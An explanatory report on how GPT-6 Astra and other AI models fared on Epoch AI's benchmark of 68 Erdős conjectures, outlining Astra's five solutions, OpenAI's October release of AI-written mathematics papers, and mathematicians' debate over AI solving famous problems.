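Epoch AI first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model made the standard single attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300. It could use Lean, Mathlib, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, and could delegate parts of the work to other AI agents.

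Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, a score of 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Astra disproved #74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved #126 in 16 hours for $247.

Astra also disproved #1 in the same run, but this did not count because it cost $405, over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI enforced the limit using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that had cost at most $300. This correction is imperfect because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently with an accurate display.

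Astra's lead of two problems is probably real, although a lead that small could easily be luck when each model gets one attempt per conjecture. Epoch AI later repeated the two problems with Astra, which solved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each failed on both problems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level questions with known answers. Tier 4 questions require an answer but not a Lean proof, so mathematical difficulty alone does not explain the gap between 98% and 3%.

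Epoch AI said it would keep testing new models as they were released. Solutions to the 68 conjectures will gradually enter training data, and Epoch AI can then exclude the affected conjectures when comparing models. This was not yet necessary as of 29 October 2026 because, according to Epoch AI, the latest published training data cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68.

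### Additional attempts

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These don't count towards its score, but they raised the number of resolved conjectures to five. The table covers all attempts, including the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost and working time of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 (27 h), $1,384 (84 h) |
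| #74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 (5 to 19 h) |
| #126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 (8 to 17 h) |
| #548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 (20 h) |
| #571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 (41 h) |

All attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per problem. The benchmark run solved two problems for roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 each.

### Distinct subset sums (#1)

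Problem #1 is to find how small the largest member of a set of *n* whole numbers can be if all its subsets have different sums. Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18, so it was probably the oldest of his problems still open. According to *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (Hasratyan and Ruszinkó, 2026), he offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

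For four numbers, {3, 5, 6, 7} beats the powers of 2, {1, 2, 4, 8}, because its largest member is smaller and its 16 subset sums are still all different:

- 0 for the empty set, and 3, 5, 6 and 7 for single members
- 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 for pairs
- 14, 15, 16 and 18 for triples
- 21 for the whole set

This set comes from a formula that John Conway and Richard Guy published in 1968. *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (Notik, 2026) reports that the formula gives the best possible sets for up to ten numbers. For 12 numbers, Tom Bohman found a set whose largest member is 1,159, compared with 1,164 from the formula. For large *n*, the largest member of Bohman's sets from the 1990s is about 0.22002 × 2^*n*, compared with 0.5 × 2^*n* for the powers of 2.

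Erdős conjectured that the factor in front of 2^*n* cannot get arbitrarily close to 0. The best proven bounds allow it to shrink, but no faster than 1/√*n*. This is because the sum of a random subset usually lies within about √*n* × *N* of the average, where *N* is the largest member, so most of the 2^*n* different sums have to fit into a range of roughly that length.

Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the factor can be as small as you like. Costa (2026), in *A negative answer to the Erdős-Sárkőzy question*, isolates the part of the construction that matters:

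- Let *Q* be a power of 2. Find whole numbers *a*₁, …, *a*_*d* such that the total *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*_*d* *x*_*d* is different for every choice of the *x*'s between 0 and *Q* − 1.
- Multiply each *a* by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to *Q*/2, and put all the results in one set.
- All subsets of this set have different sums. Choosing some of the multiples of *a*₁ is the same as choosing the binary digits of *x*₁, and likewise for the other *a*'s.

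If the *a*'s are 1, *Q*, *Q*², …, *Q*^(*d*−1), you get the powers of 2 again. Astra found *a*'s whose largest member is a tiny fraction of *Q*^(*d*−1), and the factor in front of 2^*n* shrinks in proportion. It got them from a sequence of larger and larger matrices whose determinants approach 0.

Bloom found it more natural to think in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If two choices of the *x*'s have the same total, their difference is a point of a certain lattice. The construction makes this lattice dense, which keeps the *a*'s small, but the origin is its only point within the range of possible differences.

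The proof did not show how large *n* has to be. Notik reports that someone named Toledo has since made the relevant step explicit and found a set of 1,701 numbers with a factor of 0.217967, about 1% below Bohman's. Costa replaced the powers of 2 with powers of 3 and answered a related question, #817, which is not on Bloom's list.

### Almost bipartite graphs (#74)

In 1982 Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked about infinite graphs in which you can make any *n* vertices bipartite by deleting at most *f*(*n*) of the edges between them. If *f*(*n*) is always 0, two colours are enough for the whole graph. They suspected that if *f*(*n*) tends to infinity, however slowly, some graph of this kind needs infinitely many colours.

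Astra proved the opposite, that there is a function *f* tending to infinity so slowly that three colours are enough for every such graph. Its argument seems to work when *f*(*n*) is of order log *n*/log log *n*, which is about 5 for a million vertices, ignoring constants. Two colours are not always enough, because a long cycle with an odd number of vertices needs three, even though deleting one edge makes it bipartite.

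Epoch AI describes the result as a counterexample, but the counterexample is only the function. Astra also had to prove something about every graph that satisfies the condition. In outline, the proof works like this:

1. It is enough to consider finite graphs. If three colours are enough for every finite part of a graph, they are enough for the whole graph.
2. Delete a few edges to destroy the shortest odd cycles, then a few more to destroy slightly longer ones, and so on. A graph without odd cycles is bipartite, so in the end two colours are enough.
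3. Put the edges back one stage at a time, and use a third colour to repair the colouring. Each stage restores only a few edges, so you can control where the third colour appears and still make the next repair.

After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of #74 contain three different arguments.

### Prime factors of pair sums (#126)

Problem #126 is to determine how few primes can appear as factors of the pair sums of a set of *n* numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 7 have the pair sums 3, 8 and 9, and the only primes that divide these are 2 and 3. Erdős and Turán proved in their first joint paper, in 1934, that the number of primes is at least of order log *n*. Erdős later asked several times for a proof that it grows faster than log *n*.

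You can obtain the logarithm by repeatedly halving the set:

- Take an odd prime *p* that divides at least one of the pair sums. Write each member of the set as a power of *p* times a number *m* that *p* does not divide.
- The remainder of *m* on division by *p* is either below *p*/2 or above it. Keep whichever group of members is larger, which is at least half of the set.
- If *a* and *b* are both in this group, their *m*'s cannot add up to a multiple of *p*. It follows that *p* divides *a* + *b* no more times than it divides both *a* and *b*.
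- Do the same for every other odd prime that divides a pair sum. If there are fewer than about log₂ *n* of these primes, at least three numbers remain at the end.
- Among any three numbers there are two, *a* and *b*, for which 2 divides *a* + *b* at most one more time than it divides both *a* and *b*. So *a* + *b* divides both 2*a* and 2*b*, and is therefore at most twice the smaller number. This is impossible if *a* and *b* are different.

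This argument discards half of the remaining set for each prime, so it cannot give a lower bound better than logarithmic. Astra proved that the number of primes is at least of order √*n*. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, that raises the bound from about 14 to 1,000. The numbers from 1 to *n* give an upper limit of order *n*/log *n*, or about 72,000. The true growth rate between these bounds is still unknown.

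Astra's four proofs include three different arguments. They give the exponents 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2, and all three are fairly short and elementary.

### Trees in graphs (#548)

A tree is a connected graph without cycles. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph contains every tree on *k* vertices if its vertices have more than *k* − 2 neighbours on average. This threshold cannot be lowered, because in a graph made of separate cliques with *k* − 1 vertices each, every vertex has exactly *k* − 2 neighbours, but no clique has enough vertices to contain a tree on *k* vertices.

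A weaker version of the conjecture, which requires twice as many edges, is easy to prove. The exact version remained unproved for sixty years, although mathematicians proved many special cases. According to *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026), Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós, Miklós Simonovits and Szemerédi announced an elaborate proof for large trees in 2015 but never shared it publicly. In September 2026, Reed and Stein proved the case in which the graph is large and the tree has at least a fixed fraction of the graph's number of vertices, in *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs*.

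Astra's proof covers every case and is very short. *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (Riordan and Scott, 2026) simplifies it to about a page. Let *v* be the first vertex in a random ordering of the graph's vertices, and let *T* be a rooted tree with *t* vertices. An edge from *v* to a vertex *w* "jumps" over *T* if the vertices before *w* contain a copy of *T* with its root at *v*.

Riordan and Scott prove that the average number of edges that jump over *T* is at least *d* − *t* + 1, where *d* is the average number of neighbours in the graph. The conjecture follows by removing an end vertex from the desired tree and marking its neighbour as the root. The smaller tree has *k* − 1 vertices, so the average number of jumping edges is at least *d* − *k* + 2. This is positive when *d* is greater than *k* − 2, so some order must have a jumping edge. That edge and the copy it jumps over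 form the desired tree.

The proof of the bound builds up *T* from smaller trees:

1. **One vertex.** Every edge at *v* jumps over a single vertex, so the average is *d*, as the formula requires.
2. **The root has one neighbour.** Remove the root to get a tree *A* with *t* − 1 vertices, and mark the old root's neighbour as the new root. The average number of edges that jump over *A* is at least *d* − *t* + 2. For each such edge, swap the positions of its two ends. The copy of *A* now has its root at the far end of the edge, with its other vertices between the two ends. A random order is still random after the swap, so the average number of edges of this new kind is also at least *d* − *t* + 2. If *v* has several of them, the one to the earliest vertex, together with its copy of *A*, forms a copy of *T*, and all the others jump over it. You therefore lose at most one edge, which leaves *d*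 − *t* + 1.
3. **The root has several neighbours.** Split *T* into two trees, *A* and *B*, that share only the root. Look for copies of *A* from the front of the order and copies of *B* from the back. If *A* has *a* vertices and *B* has *b*, the averages are at least *d* − *a* + 1 and *d* − *b* + 1. But *v* has only *d* edges on average, so the two groups of edges must overlap in at least *d* − *a* − *b* + 2 edges, which equals *d* − *t* + 1. For each edge in the overlap, *A* lies before its far end and *B* lies after it. Now move the block at the back that contains *B* to just after *v*, so that the edge jumps over both. This move is reversible, so the order is still random.

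The smallest interesting case is a path of three vertices. Removing an end leaves a single edge. An edge from *v* to *w* jumps over it if *v* has another neighbour before *w*. This is true of every edge at *v* except the one to its earliest neighbour, so the average is at least *d* − 1.

*Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* describes the proof as "a shock to many" and lists eight papers that had already explained, simplified or extended it. Riordan and Scott also adapted the proof to prove a conjecture about trees in directed graphs.

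### Rational exponents (#571)

Problem #571 is about ex(*n*;*G*), the most edges a graph on *n* vertices can have without containing *G*. Erdős and Simonovits conjectured that for every rational α with 1 ≤ α < 2, some bipartite *G* has ex(*n*;*G*) ≍ *n*^α. Part 2 of #713 is a kind of converse, that no other exponents occur. Astra did not resolve it.

*On the rational Turán exponents conjecture* (Kang, Kim and Liu, 2018) lists the exponents between 1 and 2 that mathematicians had achieved after decades of work: 7/5 and the fractions of the form 1 + 1/*m*, 2 − 1/*m* and 2 − 2/*m*. Boris Bukh and David Conlon had proved a version of the conjecture in which several graphs are forbidden at once, and later papers added many more exponents for single graphs.

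Conlon and seven co-authors explain Astra's proof in *A proof of the rational exponents conjecture*. The proof's main step turns a bipartite graph *H* into a new graph *H*′. It replaces each edge of *H* with a path of *k* edges, then adds two new vertices, one joined to every original vertex on one side of *H* and the other to every original vertex on the other side. If ex(*n*;*H*) ≪ *n*^β, then ex(*n*;*H*′) ≪ *n*^(1 + 1/(*k* + 2 − β)).

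You can start with a star, a single vertex joined to several others, which has exponent 1. With *k* = 1, the new graph has two vertices both joined to all the star's outer vertices, and the formula gives 3/2. Applying the step again with *k* = 2 gives 7/5, and a third time with *k* = 1 gives 13/8, which was not on the 2018 list.

You can show that every fraction is reachable by working backwards. For 13/8, subtracting 1 and inverting the result gives 8/5, which is 1 + 3/5. So *k* is 1, and the previous exponent is 2 − 3/5 = 7/5. The denominator falls at every step, here from 8 to 5, so you always get back to 1.

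This gives only upper bounds. The matching lower bounds come from Bukh and Conlon's earlier work, which uses random polynomials to construct graphs with many edges.

Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five proofs, but it is also close to existing work. Conlon and his co-authors trace it to four earlier lines of research, including a 2021 paper by Conlon, Oliver Janzer and Joonkyung Lee. That paper's central lemma is almost the same as the new proof's, but adds one new vertex instead of two. Kang and colleagues had shown that a conjecture about replacing edges with longer paths would imply #571. Astra's main step takes the place of that conjecture, which is still open.

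### How hard the five problems were

Bloom had warned that some of his problems might have surprisingly simple solutions, and #126 and #548 did. Many people had worked on #548, and Astra found its short proof in only one of three attempts. But Astra solved #126 every time, in three different ways, which suggests that #126 looked harder than it was. The same is probably true of #74, which Astra once disproved for $47.

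The solution to #571 is harder to classify. It could be described as a small change to well-known techniques, which was Bloom's criticism of earlier AI solutions to obscure problems. But specialists had spent years developing these techniques specifically to solve this problem, without finding the change that worked.

The five solutions also weaken the idea that AI solves famous problems mainly by constructing counterexamples, as it did for #90, #146 and #183. Only #1 fits that description well. The proofs of #126 and #548 cover every set or graph of a certain kind, as does the main part of the disproof of #74.

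### The conjectures Astra did not resolve

Astra resolved none of the other 63 conjectures. Epoch AI completed between two and five attempts at 56 of them, 172 in total.

Three failures are only moderate evidence that a problem is beyond a model. Astra solved #548 and #571 in one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving a problem is one in three per attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Some of the 56 could therefore have been within its reach, though it is very unlikely that most of them were.

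A failed attempt also doesn't show whether Astra lacked the mathematical idea or ran out of money while writing the proof in Lean, which was a huge job for #90. Because it requires a Lean proof, the benchmark favours conjectures with short elementary proofs, which need little that is missing from Mathlib. This makes it less surprising that several of the five solved problems had such proofs.

The benchmark gives no credit for some useful results. If a model proved that one of the Erdős conjectures implies a famous unsolved problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, the benchmark would record a failure, although Adamczewski and Bloom say mathematicians would often regard that proof as the definitive result on the Erdős conjecture.

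Epoch AI's published runs cover only Bloom's selection, so they cannot show directly that those problems are harder than the rest on the website. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 2.5% of the unselected statements it tried, about the same as Astra's 3% on Bloom's selection, but Astra is a newer model and had a different budget. A fair comparison would require running Astra on 68 problems drawn at random from the 587 that Bloom left out, with the same budget of $300 per problem.

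## Which of the 68 have been solved since

According to Epoch AI's page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had been solved by 29 October 2026, eight weeks after Epoch AI published the list. The count was the same on 23 November. It includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so the 25% is not a benchmark score.

GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 17 for Epoch AI by the day of publication. The other 12 were solved over the next eight weeks, many of them in papers that OpenAI released together on 6 October. The table lists Astra's five and one from OpenAI's release, the plane-colouring problem. Epoch AI's page lists the rest, with links to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs.

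| Conjecture | Outcome | Solved by | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1, distinct subset sums | Disproved | Astra, run by Epoch AI | By 1 September |
| #74, almost bipartite graphs | Disproved | Astra, run by Epoch AI | By 1 September |
| #126, prime factors of pair sums | Proved | Astra, run by Epoch AI | By 1 September |
| #548, trees in graphs | Proved | Astra, run by Epoch AI | By 1 September |
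| #571, rational exponents | Proved | Astra, run by Epoch AI | By 1 September |
| #508, "exactly 5" | Disproved | An unreleased OpenAI model | 6 October |

Astra had failed at least once on each of the twelve conjectures solved later. It had failed two or more times on at least five of them, because Epoch AI had completed repeated attempts at all but seven of the 63 conjectures that Astra left unsolved. So a few failures by the best model of August were weak evidence that a conjecture would still be open in October.

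Epoch AI will have 51 conjectures left if it excludes the solved ones when it tests models trained after October. Problem #242, on writing 4/*n* as a sum of three unit fractions, is probably one of the 51, since Trybushnyi was still publishing partial progress on it in November.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI published 722 papers at once, all from the same unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The papers cover most areas of mathematics.

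The model had tried about 4,000 open problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the prompt's instruction that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Ten months earlier, Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved.

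According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000, a range that includes Epoch AI's limit of $300. The two figures are not quite comparable because Epoch AI's limit also has to cover a complete Lean proof.

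OpenAI's release fully solves about 63% of its 372 problems and special cases of another 27%, according to Leech and colleagues. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, though news reports often said that OpenAI had solved all 372. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for them.

Many of the papers came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported 127 solved problems with Lean code. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share of the 372 with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, none of which had a Lean version, and repaired 14 others.

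OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed to solve, and it published prompts for only ten of the results. Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat the claim about one agent and one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. His doubt is about how much help the model had, which does not affect whether a Lean proof is valid.

### Five colours are not enough for the plane

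*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a combinatorics result titled "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors". De Grey had shown in 2018 that four colours are not enough. The hexagon pattern shows that seven are enough, so the answer to #508 is therefore 6 or 7. By the theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős, some finite set of points also needs more than five colours.

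The result disproves "exactly 5" and leaves the other two entries for #508 undecided, but those two are now more closely connected. Before October, both could have been false. Now exactly one of them must be true, and there are two ways to find out which:

- **A way to paint the plane with six colours** would show that the answer is 6.
- **A finite set of points that needs seven colours** would show that the answer is 7. If 7 is correct, the same theorem guarantees that such a set exists, though it may be far too large to find.

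A set that needs seven colours rules out five and six, so together with the hexagon pattern it proves "exactly 7". But to prove "exactly 6", a model taking the benchmark would need both a six-colour painting and its own Lean proof that five colours are not enough.

### Two other results in the release

The result that drew the most excitement is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The important zeros have real part between 0 and 1. A zero with real part σ contributes an error of about *x*^σ to the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x*.

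Until October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The total error is therefore at most about *x*^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. The theorem also has a Lean proof, with a nine-line formal statement.

This is a major advance in the theory of primes, but it does not by itself settle #5, the conjecture about prime gaps on Bloom's list. Near 10^80, the average gap between primes is about 184, while an error of *x*^(7/8) is about 10^70. The theorem can therefore be used to count the primes in stretches longer than 10^70, but it gives no information about individual gaps.

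The model also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5, but other equations have none. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions.

The natural way to extend the 1970 theorem is to look for equations that have a solution in fractions exactly when one chosen number is whole. Adding such equations to any problem about whole numbers would turn it into a problem about fractions. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which the 1970 theorem rules out. Nobody had found such equations, and the model's proof doesn't need them. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers in the release, so checking it by hand means checking those too.

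### Solution rates on and off the list

People and AI systems appear to have solved a much larger share of Bloom's list than of the other problems. You would expect the opposite if his problems were harder and everyone had tried all the problems equally.

The site had 565 solved problems in August, and Willems gives 576 for 17 October. Even if all 11 newly solved problems were ones that Bloom left out, they would be only 1.9% of those 587, compared with 25% of his list. Astra's five solutions are probably among the 11, since Bloom had written about them on the site. That would leave six for the 587 problems, or 1%.

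However, the October figure is clearly out of date. Although it is from 11 days after OpenAI's release, the whole site had gained fewer solutions than the 17 that Epoch AI soon counted on Bloom's list alone. In the nine or ten months before August, the number of solved problems had risen by about 15 a month. The database also still classed five problems with a Lean solution as unresolved, because a solution can be recorded before a person reviews it and changes the status.

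The delay is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the two rates to match, about 147 of the 587 omitted problems would need solutions. If these came from OpenAI's release, they would correspond to roughly 40% of its 372 families, even though the release covers most areas of mathematics.

The table compares these rates with OpenAI's results on other sets of problems.

| Set of problems | Solved | Share |
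|---|---|---|
| Bloom's 68 conjectures, by 29 October | 17 | 25% |
| The 587 open problems Bloom left out, as recorded by 17 October | At most 11 | At most 1.9% |
| A "top 500" of open problems in all of mathematics, as ranked by AI models | 90, in OpenAI's release | 18% |
| The roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried | About 234 in full | 6% |

If OpenAI tried all 63 conjectures that Astra had left unsolved, and its model supplied all twelve later solutions, its success rate on them would be 19%. That is almost the same as its rate on the "top 500" and about three times its rate on all 4,000 problems. OpenAI has not said whether it tried all 63, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Bloom's problems were about as difficult for the model as other famous open problems.

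### Famous problems get more attempts

The share of problems solved depends on how many are attempted as well as how hard they are. Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 problems as major open problems, and many of the problems Bloom left out would not count as major. By October his list was also a public benchmark, which gave AI companies another reason to try the problems on it.

The effect could be very large. Suppose OpenAI had tried every problem on Bloom's list but only one in 20 of the 587 others, or about 29. If its model had solved half of those 29, the site would gain about 15 solutions, which is 2.6% of the 587. The share solved would then be about ten times higher for Bloom's list than for the omitted problems, even though the model was twice as likely to solve an omitted problem when it tried one.

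Famous problems may also be easier for an AI model than their reputations suggest, because mathematicians have published many more partial results on them than on neglected problems. Astra's proof of #571, for example, depended on techniques that specialists had developed for that problem.

The comparison therefore cannot establish whether Bloom picked the hardest problems, but it does show that his selection did little to keep AI from solving them. Astra scored 3% in August, and two months later a quarter of the problems had solutions. The comparison is also modest evidence that the problems are important, since an AI company chose to work on many of them.

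### Areas and Sidon sets

Of the five conjectures Astra solved, three were among the 20 about graphs, set systems and finite planes, and only two were among the 37 about whole numbers. Five entries picked at random from the 68 would include at least three from the first group about 15% of the time, so this difference could easily be chance. The Lean requirement, which favours elementary proofs, may also have contributed to it.

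None of the five was among the seven entries about Sidon sets. This is only weak evidence about whether one new insight could settle all seven, because five entries picked at random would include none of them more than half the time.

### The Fields medallists' objection

On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. Three days later, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it.

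By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed, according to Hindustan Times. They worried that an AI solution could end a line of research too early. Mathematicians often work on a famous problem for decades and invent new methods and questions along the way. If a model solves it first, people may stop working on it without learning anything that helps elsewhere.

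The objection clearly applies to OpenAI, which says it began testing its model on more open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for the model. It also applies to Bloom's list, because he chose problems that mathematicians care about.

In their paper, Adamczewski and Bloom had already conceded part of the argument, writing that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems rather than to find them, and that Erdős was celebrated as much for his questions as for his theorems. They cite Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial lemmas should be is often much harder than proving them. They also write that the effect of AI solutions on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the ideas, and that this work "has only begun".

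They still think the benchmark is worth having, because it shows what AI systems can do under controlled conditions. That does not answer the medallists' objection, which is about what happens to mathematics when companies compete to solve such problems.

Soon after Astra's solutions, mathematicians simplified the proof of #548 and used ideas from that proof and from the disproof of #1 to settle other questions. Bloom describes his own explanations on the website as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

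A few short proofs are much easier to absorb than 722 papers, many of them more than 100 pages long. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained about a flood of almost impenetrable papers and about secrecy at AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI had consulted an independent group of nine mathematicians before the October release, and has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study the results.

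Lean does not solve this problem, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone understanding why. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.
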